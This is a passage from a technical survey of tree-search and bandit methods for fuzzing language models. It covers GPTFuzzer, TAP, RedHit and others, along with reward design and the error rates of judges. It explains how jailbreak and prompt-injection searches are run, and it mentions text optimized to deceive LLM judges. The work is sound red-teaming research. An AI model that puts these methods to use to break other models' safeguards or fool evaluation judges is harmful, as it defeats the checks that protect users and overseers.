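They also tested UCT on artificial games with two moves per position and a depth of 20 moves, using a different bonus that depended on depth. UCT found the correct first move within about as many evaluations as alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games. Monte Carlo search that picked its moves at random kept making mistakes.

GPTFuzzer's tree does not meet the conditions of the proof. It keeps gaining children, the search sometimes stops at an inner node, and the program lowers the reward when the path is long. Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee may come into force too late to be useful. One of Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorems limits how often the search is expected to play a worse arm. With UCB1's usual bonus and no drift, the limit is

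32 (ln n) / Δ² + 5.3

where Δ is the difference between the average rewards of the best arm and the worse one. Consider two seeds, one that succeeds 30 percent of the time and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time, so that Δ = 0.2. For 500 queries, the formula allows nearly 5,000 plays of the worse seed, ten times as many as the whole budget. The limit does not fall below the total number of queries until there are about 7,100 of them. The rule may well do better than its limit, but at this budget the theorem does not show that it beats picking seeds at random.

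### A tree that misleads UCT

UCT can also take an extremely long time to find the best branch. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree in which every step towards the best reward looks like the worse move. With 20 levels, one move at the root gives a guaranteed reward of 0.95, and the other leads to the next level, where one move gives 0.90 and the other again leads down. The guaranteed reward falls by 0.05 at each level until the last node, where one move gives 0 and the other gives 1.

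Until the search finds the reward of 1, each node on the path towards it has a lower mean than its sibling, so UCT visits it less often. The number of visits needed therefore at least doubles with every level, reaching more than a million over 20 levels. Near the root, the number grows much faster, because the bonus of a rarely visited node rises only with the logarithm of its parent's visits. Coquelin and Munos showed that if a node on the path has received n visits, its parent must have received at least e^(n/2D²), where D is the number of levels. In a tree of 20 levels, the node seven levels below the root needs about 8,000 visits. By this formula, its parent needs about 28,000 and the next node up needs more than 10¹⁵, with five more nodes above that, including the root.

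Coquelin and Munos give a figure of at least 10^156,837 visits for a 20-level tree, using a bonus that grows faster than UCT's. The derivation of this figure contains an algebraic error. It squares an inequality repeatedly, so the exponents in the denominator should add up as 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, but the paper adds them as 1 + 2 + 3. The result for UCT's own bonus does not depend on this figure.

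Fuzzing trees are usually much shallower, but they can mislead a search in the same way. In a tree of conversations, a direct approach might reliably get a mediocre score, while several harmless opening messages that score nothing could lead to a complete failure of the target. UCT would use most of its queries on the direct approach. GPTFuzzer could not build on the opening messages, because it discards every mutant that fails.

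Coquelin and Munos propose several remedies. One, Flat-UCB, gives each inner node the highest upper bound of any leaf below it, so the search can still find a good leaf when poor ones lower the average. In the worst case, however, the search has to try every leaf, and a binary tree with 20 levels has about a million.

Another remedy, the Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST), uses similarities within a branch. For each inner node, it calculates two upper bounds and uses the smaller. The first is the highest bound among the node's children. The second is the node's own mean, plus the usual allowance for chance, plus a number δ that limits how far any leaf in the branch can fall below the best one. If δ is small, a low average is good evidence that the branch contains nothing valuable, and the search can abandon it without trying every leaf. In fuzzing, δ represents how similar the success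 rates of related prompts are assumed to be. A tester would need to know this number to use BAST safely, because if δ were too small, the search could abandon a branch that contained the best prompt.

### When the goal is one failure or the best branch

Low regret means the search uses few queries on poor branches. This suits testers who want as many failures as possible from a fixed number of queries and who count repeated failures in full, but other testers have different goals.

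A tester may need only one failure for each test question. In GPTFuzzer's single-question experiments, each run ended at the first failure. Until then, a yes-or-no judge gives only zeros, so every mean is zero and the scores differ only in their bonuses. UCT then always picks the seed with the fewest visits, which amounts to taking the seeds in rotation. The tree also doesn't grow, because the program discards mutants that don't cause a failure. Unless GPTFuzzer carried results over from one question to the next, its tree search could not have improved on simple rotation in these experiments. UCT can help find a first failure only if the reward reflects partial progress or the search uses results from other questions.

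A tester may instead want to find the most productive branch, for example to choose one prompt for testing other models. The relevant loss is then simple regret, the difference between the best branch and the one the tester finally chooses. Rewards collected during the search do not count. Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best method for this purpose. They cite a result by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz that UCB1 reduces simple regret only at a polynomial rate, while other rules can reduce it exponentially. UCB1 concentrates its trials on the current favourite, but the search also needs many trials of the runner-up to decide which of the two is better.

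### Priors and random selection

A search can use information about a node before trying it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has a neural network that estimates how promising each move is. AlphaZero multiplies a move's exploration bonus by this estimate, called a prior, whereas the bonus in UCT depends only on visit counts. Its search therefore tries promising moves early and may leave unpromising ones untested for a long time.

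Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, adapted this kind of search to a language model's own output. They trained a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished text, so the search could score a node without completing it. Their search reached a depth of 64 steps, compared with at most ten in the two earlier methods they discuss. A fuzzer could use a similar network to estimate which prompts are likely to succeed before it sends them to the target. But the network would need examples of past successes, and it might steer the search towards weaknesses testers already know about.

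GPTFuzzer's results suggest that prior information about seeds can save many queries. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, it used an average of 178 queries per question when it started with all 77 seeds, but only 22 when it started with the five that had done best in an earlier test on the same model. Choosing five seeds in advance is equivalent to giving the other 72 a prior of zero. The earlier test took 7,700 queries, though, so this approach reduces the total only over many questions.

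UCT always picks the node with the highest score, even if its lead is tiny. *TreeMind*, a tool that reproduces crashes in Android apps from users' bug reports, chooses at random instead, with higher-scoring nodes more likely to win. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *TREEMIND*, introduced this because a language model supplies the tool's rewards, and its errors could make the search settle too early on a poor action. The probability of choosing a node is proportional to

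e^(score / τ)

where τ is called the temperature. This is the softmax function. A low temperature nearly always selects the top node, and a high one makes the choice almost even.

Chen and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1.8 and found that other values made little difference. With rewards between 0 and 1, a temperature that high would largely cancel the effect of the scores. In the three-child example at c = 0.5, it would give A a 35 percent chance, C 33 percent and B 32 percent, whereas a temperature of 0.1 would give A 71 percent, C 16 percent and B 13 percent. A fuzzer using this rule would therefore have to choose τ to suit the scale of its rewards. TreeMind reproduced 64.5 percent of 93 reported bugs, compared with 45.2 percent for the best earlier tool, but this result reflects the whole system, not only how it selects nodes.

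Random selection helps when a tester sends many queries at once, because it spreads them over several nodes. A deterministic rule keeps choosing the same node until the first results arrive, unless the program adjusts the visit counts before then.

### Keeping only the best few candidates

Some methods avoid the choice between old and new nodes by working through the tree one level at a time. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), published in 2023, is a well-known example for language models. A model writes several variations of each prompt at the current level, and another model removes those that have strayed from the test request. The target answers the rest, and a judge scores the answers. TAP then keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prompts for the next level. Feng and colleagues tested a similar method for generating text and compared it to beam search, which keeps a fixed number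 of partial sequences at each step.

This procedure needs no visit counts or exploration constant, and the tester can calculate the maximum number of queries in advance. The search always goes deeper, because it never returns to an earlier level. But one unlucky refusal can push a promising prompt below the cut-off, and TAP then drops it permanently, whereas UCT would lower its score and could return to it later. The judge also has to give graded scores, because with only yes-or-no answers most prompts would tie at zero and the search would have to choose among them arbitrarily.

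### Letting a language model choose

A language model can also choose the next node. It could read the prompts and responses in the tree and notice, for instance, that two branches use the same idea, which a formula based on means and visit counts cannot do. But it also has to balance exploration and exploitation, and *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability separately.

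One experiment used trees with rewards hidden at a few leaves. At each step, the model chose a node, then saw its children and a noisy estimate of its value. The main measure was how often the model ever reached the leaf with the highest reward. This is closer to the goal of fuzzing than low regret is. On binary trees six levels deep with eight rewarded leaves, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, did about as well as choosing at random among the unvisited nodes it had seen. It did worse when it reasoned before answering. Algorithms including a version of UCT outperformed the model.

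Kim and colleagues gave the model a more realistic task, which was to find a target academic paper by moving from one paper to another. They trained it on records of searches by a larger language model and by UCT. Before training, the model found the target in 26.2 percent of runs when it chose the nodes itself and 28.6 percent when UCT chose them. After training, the figures were 50.0 and 54.8 percent. Each figure has an uncertainty of seven or eight percentage points, so the test shows a benefit from training but does not settle whether UCT chooses better than the model.

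These results come from one small model and tasks other than fuzzing, so a larger model might choose better. The nodes in the binary trees also had no content for the model to interpret, which removed its main advantage over a formula. Using a model to choose nodes in a fuzzer would add another model call to every round, and the record it has to read would grow with each trial, whereas UCT needs only two stored numbers per node.

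## Turning sampled completions into a reward

UCT compares nodes by their mean reward, so it can only favour the right branch if the reward reflects how often an input makes the target fail. The search computes this reward from sampled completions, which vary by chance, and a judge's labels, some of which are wrong. More samples reduce the chance variation but do not correct the judge's errors.

### Yes-or-no labels and graded scores

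A yes-or-no label needs a rule for borderline completions. Yu and colleagues sorted responses into four classes. In a full refusal, the model declines. In a partial refusal, it adopts the role or tone the prompt asks for but withholds the forbidden content. Partial compliance provides the content with a warning, and full compliance provides it without one. GPTFuzzer gives both kinds of compliance a reward of 1 and both kinds of refusal a reward of 0. A partial refusal and a partial compliance can look similar because both follow the prompt to some extent, but the first earns 0 and the second earns 1.

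A graded score can show which of two inputs came closer to causing a failure when neither did. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of hallucination, which here means answers about a picture that are not supported by the picture, the instructions or known facts. The yes-or-no measure mainly checks whether an answer matches a known wrong one, while the graded measure has a GPT model rate the severity from 0 to 10. The graded measure agreed with human annotators more often (80.2 percent of the time, against 74.1 percent), but it caught only 74.6 percent of the hallucinations, while the yes-or-no measure caught 90.5 percent. Two more detailed measures, which split each answer into separate claims and checked each one, agreed with the annotators only 62 and 64 percent of the time, so more detail does not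 necessarily make a reward more accurate.

Averaging graded scores also loses information. An input that always scores 0.5 has the same mean as one that scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, but only the second ever produces a complete failure.

### Averaging over questions and samples

When GPTFuzzer looks for a prompt that works on many test questions, it combines each new text with each of the 100 questions and sends the 100 resulting prompts to the target. The reward is the share of responses that the judge counts as failures, and GPTFuzzer adds the text to the pool if this share is above zero. A budget of 50,000 queries is therefore enough for only 500 new texts.

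In return, each reward is much more precise. If a node's true failure rate is r and the search samples m independent completions, the observed share has a standard error (its typical distance from r) of

√(r(1 − r) / m)

At a failure rate of 30 percent, the standard error is 46 percentage points for one completion and 4.6 points for 100.

The average does not show how the failures are distributed across questions. A text that always causes a failure on 30 of 100 questions and never on the other 70 scores 0.30 every time. A text that causes a failure 30 percent of the time on every question also scores about 0.30, but a tester who repeats it often enough will get a failure on all 100.

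With a fixed query budget, sampling more completions per node means exploring fewer nodes. If a node fails 5 percent of the time, sampling it 20 times instead of once raises the chance of seeing a failure from 5 to 64 percent. But 20 samples still give a poor estimate of the failure rate, because the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the rate itself.

If the tester wants only one failure and knows nothing about the nodes, querying new nodes is better than querying the same one repeatedly. Suppose half of all inputs never make the target fail and the other half do so 10 percent of the time. Querying 20 random inputs once each finds a failure with probability 64 percent, compared with 44 percent for querying one random input 20 times, because half the time that one input never makes the target fail.

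Repeated sampling is useful when the tester has to decide which node is better. If one node has a failure rate of 15 percent and another 5 percent, the standard error of the 10-point difference is 9.4 points with 20 samples per node and 4.2 points with 100. But 500 queries cover only five nodes at 100 samples each. Tree search can use fewer samples per node because it pools results across a branch, provided that related inputs behave alike. A tester who can read the target's token probabilities can instead use probability mass as the reward.

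*RedHit* (Sorkhpour, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS to search for prompt injections, which are inputs written to override a model's instructions or safeguards. At each node, it sampled six replies to the prompt and set the reward to the share that a detector flagged. A prompt counted as successful if this share reached a threshold, for which the paper tested ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. With six replies, the ten thresholds give only six different requirements, since 0.2 and 0.3, for example, both require two flagged replies. The threshold strongly affects which prompts count as successful. If each reply has a 30 percent chance of being flagged, the prompt has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one flagged reply, a 26 percent chance of getting at least three, and a less than 0.1 percent chance of getting all six.

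### Small batches first, full tests last

A search can also vary the number of samples, testing many candidates roughly and only the best ones thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues do this with a bandit algorithm that chooses among policies. Each policy is a set of changes to the question and the picture, with a strength for each change. For every combination of hallucination type and question format, their program creates 1,024 policies and tries each on a batch of four randomly chosen examples. An upper-confidence-bound rule or a simpler bandit rule then assigns 16 more batches. The program then tests the three policies with the highest means on all the training examples and keeps the best.

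By default, the initial round takes 4,096 queries and the bandit only 64, so the method is mostly a single large screening. Four examples per policy is very few. If the reward were a yes-or-no label and every policy caused hallucinations 30 percent of the time, about eight of the 1,024 policies would score four out of four by luck. A much better policy, with a rate of 60 percent, would score four out of four only 13 percent of the time.

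The full test at the end replaces a lucky score with a better estimate, but it can't recover a good policy that had an unlucky first batch. The test is also fairly small. Many hallucination types have about 200 examples, and the program uses a fifth of them for the search, so a full test covers at most about 40. At a rate of 30 percent, the standard error is still about seven percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues compared the bandit with hill climbing, which repeatedly alters a single policy and keeps the change if it does at least as well on a small batch. The bandit took 37 minutes on eight GPUs and hill climbing took ten and a half hours on one, so the bandit used about half as much GPU time. But the bandit needs more queries. According to their formulas, it requires about 4,280 evaluations for a group with 40 training examples, while hill climbing requires at most 748. The bandit therefore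 suits a tester who can run many queries in parallel better than one who pays for each query. Fuzzing exposed additional errors, raising GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 28.2 to 34.2 percent.

### How often the judge is wrong

GPTFuzzer's judge is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 responses by hand, trained the model on 80 percent of them, and tested it on the remaining 1,540, which answered questions not used in training. They also tested four other judges on the same responses. The true positive rate is the share of real failures that a judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other responses that it flags.

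| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Time for 1,540 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of common refusal phrases | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI moderation system | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

The classifier was the most accurate and nearly the fastest. Yu and colleagues still found responses that it misjudged, usually ones that people also had trouble classifying.

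The rarer real failures are, the less a tester can trust a flagged completion. The accuracy figures imply that about 35 percent of the test responses were real failures, and at that rate 95 percent of the flagged responses were real failures. With the same error rates, that share would fall to about 79 percent if 10 percent of completions were real failures, and to about 26 percent if 1 percent were. In the 1 percent case, 10,000 completions would include 100 real failures, and the judge would flag 94 of them along with 268 of the other 9,900 completions.

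These error rates may not hold for other targets, because all the labelled responses came from ChatGPT. The false positive rate was probably much lower on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one experiment on that model, GPTFuzzer used all 500 queries allowed per question on 25 of 46 questions, and its judge flagged none of the responses. If the false positive rate were 2.7 percent and errors were independent, the chance of this happening on any given question would be about one in a million. The 26 percent figure therefore illustrates the effect of a small error rate and is not an estimate of how GPTFuzzer's judge performed on Llama-2.

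Judges vary widely in how many failures they catch. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges on 596 completions that people had labelled. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4 percent of the failures, but only 83.5 percent of the completions it flagged were real failures, so it reported about 17 percent more failures than there were. The other three judges, all general chat models, were right about 81 to 94 percent of the completions they flagged but caught only 6 to 65 percent of the failures. A search guided by the judge that caught 6 percent would receive a reward of zero for nearly every failure it found.

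A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct the overall failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

in an equivalent form, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by splitting the flagged completions into correctly flagged failures and false alarms. With the error rates of GPTFuzzer's judge, a flagged rate of 5 percent corresponds to a true rate of 2.5 percent. A flagged rate of 2 percent gives a negative result, a sign of sampling error or of error rates that do not apply to these completions.

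If a judge catches one failure in five and raises no false alarms, a flagged rate of 10 percent means a true rate of 50 percent. The formula corrects an average, but it doesn't identify which flagged completions are real failures. It also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case from a test of agents that carry out transactions, and concludes that only independent human labels can then put a limit on the true rate.

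### How the search concentrates on the judge's mistakes

A judge whose errors were equally common at every node would do the search little harm. With the error rates of GPTFuzzer's judge, a node with true failure rate r would have an expected reward of

0.027 + 0.914r

This increases with r, so the nodes would stay in the right order, with slightly smaller gaps between them. The search goes wrong when the judge makes more mistakes at some nodes than at others.

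Suppose mutants of seed A make the target fail 10 percent of the time, and the judge flags 94 percent of these failures and nothing else. Mutants of seed B always produce partial refusals, which are not failures, but the judge flags 20 percent of them. A's mean reward is 0.094 and B's is 0.20. If both seeds receive equal numbers of visits, 32 percent of the flagged completions are real failures. Once UCT has shifted nine visits in ten to B, that share falls to 5 percent. The judge is as accurate as before on each seed's completions, but most of the completions it scores are now partial refusals.

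GPTFuzzer can make the problem worse by adding flagged mutants to the pool and mutating them again. In the version with 100 questions, one false positive is enough to keep a text. If the false positive rate were 2.7 percent and the errors were independent, a text that never worked would enter the pool 94 percent of the time. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, it would enter about 10 percent of the time.

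Answer length can mislead a search in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues found that their yes-or-no measure penalized long answers, because a single unsupported detail could make the whole answer count as a hallucination. Fuzzing lengthened the average prompt from 122 to 2,042 characters, and longer prompts often led to longer answers. A search could therefore raise this reward by producing longer answers, even if the model's accuracy per claim did not fall.

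*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the term judge-hacking for attacks that succeed because of the judge's errors, including methods that generate many candidates until false positives accumulate. It also notes that judges become less reliable when the responses come from other models or from models under attack, and these are the conditions a fuzzer creates. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that text optimized to deceive a language-model judge could substantially inflate its scores. A search that keeps whatever the judge rewards may find such text by accident.

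Passing every flagged completion to a second judge can remove many false positives. In the example with 1 percent real failures, a second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the share of real failures among the flagged completions from 26 to 92 percent, but it would reject 6 percent of the real failures. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false positives, the share would reach only 40 percent. Two judges trained on similar data, or built on the same language model, may well share that many mistakes. In *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) required 75 percent agreement among several judge models before counting a success and checked a tenth of the cases by hand.

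Re-judging finds failures that the original judge missed only if the tester also checks a sample of the unflagged completions. It also cannot recover the queries that the search used on a misleading branch. Using both judges during the search would avoid some of these wasted queries, but the search could then drift towards inputs that fool both. The final check therefore needs a judge that was not used to compute the reward.

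### Filling in sparse rewards

When almost every trial earns zero, the mean rewards do little to help UCT choose between branches. RedHit makes the reward finer by averaging the labels of several detectors over all the replies to a prompt. The detectors come from Garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses. Three detectors and six replies would give 18 labels, so the reward could take 19 values instead of the seven possible with one detector.

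Combining detectors also makes the reward harder to interpret. A prompt earns 0.33 if all three detectors flag the same two replies out of six, but also if one detector flags all six and the others flag none. The first prompt probably works about a third of the time, whereas the detector that flagged every reply to the second may be reacting to something harmless. If several detectors respond to the same wording, the reward also counts the same evidence more than once. Sorkhpour and colleagues do not report the detectors' error rates, so it is unclear how much of the extra detail is useful.

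Chen and colleagues instead added terms to the reward itself. A success earns 1, plus up to 1 more for severity, and a failed attempt earns −1. The reward also includes a small bonus for unvisited nodes, a bonus for coherence, and a deduction, typically 0.1, for each step down the tree. Two failed prompts can now earn different rewards, but the difference may be unrelated to how close each came to success. For example, the coherence term measures how similar the prompt is to the response, so a refusal that restates the request could score well.

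Without this reward, the success rate on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, fell from 90 to 10 percent, and the average number of queries rose from 14.1 to 45.4. Chen and colleagues removed the whole reward, so the result does not show that the extra terms helped. The test requests succeeded 20 percent of the time when sent unchanged, twice as often as the search without its reward, which suggests that removing the reward did more than take away useful guidance.

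Another way to get more feedback from a small query budget is to have a language model predict the target's replies. In the search procedure set out by Chen and colleagues, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B writes the new test prompts and does not predict replies, although they describe their system in roughly those terms. They call the Mistral model a "world model", a term for a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Without the fine-tuning, the average number of queries rose from 14.1 to 25.4, so the fine-tuning probably reduced queries by producing better prompts. The drawback is that the search favors the kinds of prompts this model writes, so it will miss weaknesses that only other kinds would expose.

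A model that did predict replies could screen prompts before they reached the target. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate prompts would succeed, and the predictor passes 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. The target would then receive 107 prompts, of which eight would succeed, raising the success rate per query from 1 to 7.5 percent. The target's replies would expose the 99 false alarms, but the search would never test the two good prompts that were screened out. If the search computed rewards from predicted replies without checking them against the target, it would drift towards prompts on which the predictor was wrong, just as it drifts towards prompts that a judge scores wrongly.

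## Passing rewards back to ancestor nodes

Each reward updates every node on the path back to the root, so a query deep inside one family of prompts can change how the search chooses between families. Most searches average the rewards at each node. An average mixes the good and bad parts of a branch, however, and some methods add penalties or discounts, or give more weight to the best child.

### The running mean

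If a node has n visits, the search sets

new mean = (old mean × n + reward) / (n + 1)

and then raises n by one. It doesn't have to store the individual rewards, because the old mean times n is their sum. Feng and colleagues store this sum and divide it by the visit count, which gives the same result. Rearranging the formula shows how far one trial can move the mean:

new mean = old mean + (reward − old mean) / (n + 1)

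A node with one visit moves halfway towards the new reward, and a node with 99 visits moves one hundredth of the way.

In the earlier example with three seeds, the root had ten visits, and seed A had a mean of 0.5 from six of them. Suppose A's child A1 has a mean of 0.5 after two visits. The search selects A and then A1, and a mutation of A1 earns 0.6 because the judge flags 60 of 100 responses. A1's mean rises to 0.53, A's to 0.51, and the root's from 0.36 to 0.38. B and C keep their means, but their bonuses grow slightly because the root now has 11 visits. (AlphaFuzz passes back newly covered program branches instead, so its nodes pool discoveries rather than average them.)

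### What an ancestor's mean measures

A's mean averages all the trials in A's family, including mutants of A1 and A2, so it is not the success rate of A's own mutants alone. It also depends on how many trials the search gave to A1 and A2. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write a parent's mean as the average of its children's means, weighting each child by its share of the visits. In GPTFuzzer, direct mutations of the parent act like one more child. A search with access to the probability of each continuation, such as a search over the target's own output, can weight by those probabilities instead.

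The mean can change even if every seed's success rate stays the same, because its weights come from the search's past choices. If mutants of A1 succeed 40 percent of the time and mutants of A2 succeed 10 percent of the time, A's mean should be about 0.25 after ten trials of each. If 50 of the next 60 trials go to A1, it should rise to about 0.33. UCT never entirely stops trying A2, so the mean approaches 0.4 from below. Dam and colleagues therefore describe the mean as an underestimate of the node's value, defined as what the node would yield if the search always made the best choice below it. Their proof that the search eventually finds the best action allows the means to drift in this way, as long as they settle in the long run.

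A search with a few hundred queries may end well before that. For example, a seed's first 39 trials might fail and its 40th might produce a child that succeeds half the time when mutated. If the next ten trials go to this child and five succeed, the child's mean is 0.5, but the parent's is 0.12. The search uses the parent's mean when choosing at the root, so it could prefer another initial seed with a steady mean of 0.2. The parent would need about 14 more trials of this child to pass 0.2.

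A search could give older results less weight by replacing 1/(n + 1) in the second formula with a fixed fraction, such as 0.1. The parent's mean would then catch up with recent results within a few trials, but it would keep fluctuating by chance however many trials the node received. This makes a fixed fraction a poor choice when success rates are low and a single success shifts the mean a lot.

### Why failed trials count

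In GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues pass back zeros after failures as well as rewards after successes. If the search updated its nodes only after successes, then with a yes-or-no judge, every seed that had ever succeeded would have a mean reward of 1, whether it had succeeded once in two trials or once in 50. Visit counts would also stay the same after a failure, so no score would change and UCT would keep selecting the same seed until it succeeded.

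Some searches go further and give failures a negative score. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (Yu, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) searches for a plan that leads a language model to turn a written optimization problem into a working program. A program that crashes or runs out of time scores −1, and one that runs scores between 0 and 10. The search passes the score back through the steps of the plan, so a failure makes it less likely to choose those steps again. The negative score has a modest effect on this scale, since one crash and one perfect program average 4.5, compared with 5 if a crash scored zero.

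The effect is larger when rewards are only yes or no. Scoring a success as 1 and a failure as −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap between any two means. For visited nodes, this is equivalent to halving the exploration constant c. New nodes in GPTFuzzer start with a mean of zero, which on the new scale is the mean of a seed that succeeds half the time, so every new mutant would look like one of the best in the tree until the search had tried it.

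Passing back failures gives the search little guidance if there are no successes to pass back. *Legion* (2020) describes a software-testing tool that uses MCTS to decide which parts of a program to analyse. The paper names rare rewards as a weakness of the approach, giving test programs with long sequences of equality conditions as an example.

### GPTFuzzer's penalty on long paths

To keep the search from concentrating on one family of successful seeds, Yu and colleagues reduce a positive reward before passing it back:

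credited reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The path length is the number of nodes on the path, including the root. The penalty α makes a success deep in the tree worth less than one near the top, and the floor β keeps the credit for any success from becoming tiny or negative. Every node on the path receives the same credited reward, which is zero if the original reward was zero.

The path from the root through A to A1 has length 3, so with illustrative values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, A1's reward of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3. A's mean then falls from 0.50 to 0.47, and A1's falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Without the penalty, A's mean would rise to 0.51. Both nodes now look worse even though the search has found a prompt that works on 60 of 100 questions, which is more than the average in that branch.

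The penalty makes the search broader. If every mutation of A1 earned 0.6 and c were 0.5, the search without the penalty would make ten such trials before turning to C, the seed with one visit and no reward. With the penalty, it would turn to C after three. Turning to C sooner helps if C is a promising seed that had an unlucky first trial, but if C never works, it takes trials away from a productive branch earlier than necessary.

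The penalty also changes what a mean represents. With a yes-or-no reward, a success earns 0.7 at path length 3 and 0.4 at path length 6. A seed that succeeds 30 percent of the time on the shorter path has an expected credit of 0.21, and a seed on the longer path would have to succeed 52.5 percent of the time to match it. A tester who read these means as failure rates would underestimate the rate for both seeds, more severely for the deeper one. Keeping an unpenalized estimate of the failure rate as well requires storing one more number per node.

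The floor distorts the means in the other direction. At path length 3, every positive reward up to 0.5 becomes 0.2. A text that causes one failure in 100 questions therefore receives the same reward as a text that causes 50, and if that one failure is a judge's mistake, the floor multiplies its weight by twenty. The problem grows with depth because the floor applies to higher rewards. From path length 8 onwards, even a text that works on every question receives only 0.2, so the search can distinguish good texts from bad ones only by how often they receive a reward.

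Multiplying avoids this problem. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer.selection*, a third-party version of GPTFuzzer's selection rule, multiplies the reward by 1 − 0.1 × level, with a minimum factor of 0.2, where level is the selected seed's depth. If the initial seeds are at level 0, A1 is at level 1 and its reward of 0.6 becomes 0.54. A reward of 0.01 at the same level becomes 0.009, so a text that works on one question still earns far less reward than a text that works on 60.

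The two versions can therefore send the search to different parts of the tree, even though both implement the same idea. PandaGuard's documentation also describes the setting alpha as the penalty for depth, but the code uses alpha as the probability of stopping at an inner node and fixes the penalty at 0.1 per level. Raising alpha to penalize depth more would make the search stop nearer the top of the tree without changing the rewards for deep successes.

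Yu and colleagues tested their selection rule against three simpler rules. Their rule differs from those in its tree, stopping probability and penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty alone contributed.

### Discounting by distance

A discount is the more usual way to make distant rewards count for less. The search multiplies the reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it moves up the tree. With γ = 0.9, A1 would receive the full 0.6, A would receive 0.54 and the root 0.486. A1's mean would rise to 0.53, just as it would without a discount, so the search would still choose between A1 and its siblings based on their actual results. Higher up, it would favour families whose successes are close to the initial seed. A reward from seven steps below counts for about half. The discounted reward never reaches zero, so no floor is needed.

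Basaldúa (2020), in *Formal Fields*, uses a discount in a search for short programs that solve picture puzzles. A longer program can more easily fit the examples by accident and then fail on a new picture, so the discount steers the search towards shorter ones. Basaldúa notes that a larger exploration bonus would also tend to produce shorter programs, because the tree would grow wide instead of deep, but it could upset the balance between exploration and exploitation. A separate discount lets the tester adjust the preference for short programs without changing the exploration bonus.

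Fuzzing gives no comparable reason to prefer short lines of descent. Testing a prompt takes one query whether it is two or ten generations removed from an initial seed, and a failure is equally informative in both cases. A discount there only spreads the search, as GPTFuzzer's penalty does. In conversations, however, length matters because every turn is a query. Suppose conversations from one opening take three turns and succeed 40 percent of the time, while those from another take five turns and succeed 45 percent of the time. Without a discount, the second opening has the higher mean reward. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that reach the openings average 0.32 and 0.30, so the first ranks higher. It also produces more failures per query.

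### The mean or the best child

Penalties and discounts change the size of a reward but still average it with all the others. A tester who wants the single most effective prompt may care more about a branch's best child than about its average. Consider two branches, each with ten children that the search has tried ten times:

| Branch | Failures among its ten children | Mean | Best child |
|---|---|---|---|
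| P | Three in one child, none in the other nine | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Q | One in each of five children, none in the other five | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Q ranks higher by mean, and P ranks higher by maximum. The best child is probably under P. If all of P's children really caused failures 3 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of them would show three or more failures would be only about 3 percent. The nine bad children lower P's mean, but the search does not have to visit them again.

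Taking the maximum can also overestimate a branch's value by chance. If ten children each cause failures 5 percent of the time and the search tries each one ten times, there is about a 59 percent chance that at least one causes two or more failures. The branch would then have a value of 0.2 or higher, at least four times the true rate. On average, the highest observed rate among the ten children would be about 0.17. Dam and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, also overestimates values because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates.

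Wide trees with few trials per node make this worse. If the search spread the same 100 trials over 50 children, with two trials each, the best child would almost certainly have an observed rate of 0.5 or more, even though the true rate was still 5 percent. A false positive from the judge could distort the estimates even more. A new child whose only trial is a false positive has a mean of 1, and a search that passed back maxima would carry that 1 to the root. If the search passed back averages instead, and the 99 earlier trials had earned nothing, the false positive would raise the root's mean by only 0.01.

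Retesting P's best child solves part of the problem. Twenty new trials would produce about six failures if its true failure rate were 30 percent, and one if it were 5 percent. These trials must be separate from the ten used to select the child, because luck in those ten may have made it look best.

### Between the mean and the maximum

Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) proposed a rule that starts by averaging and gradually moves towards the value of best play as the number of simulations grows. In a two-player game, best play means that each side picks the move that is best for itself. A fuzzer has no opponent, so best play means taking the maximum of the children's values. The reasoning is that early maxima mostly reflect chance, whereas late averages mostly reflect visits to children the search has already rejected. *A Unified Perspective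 on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) gives the same rule of thumb, with averages for few simulations and maxima for many.

Dam and colleagues combine the two in one formula, the power mean:

value = (sum over children of visit share × mean^p)^(1/p)

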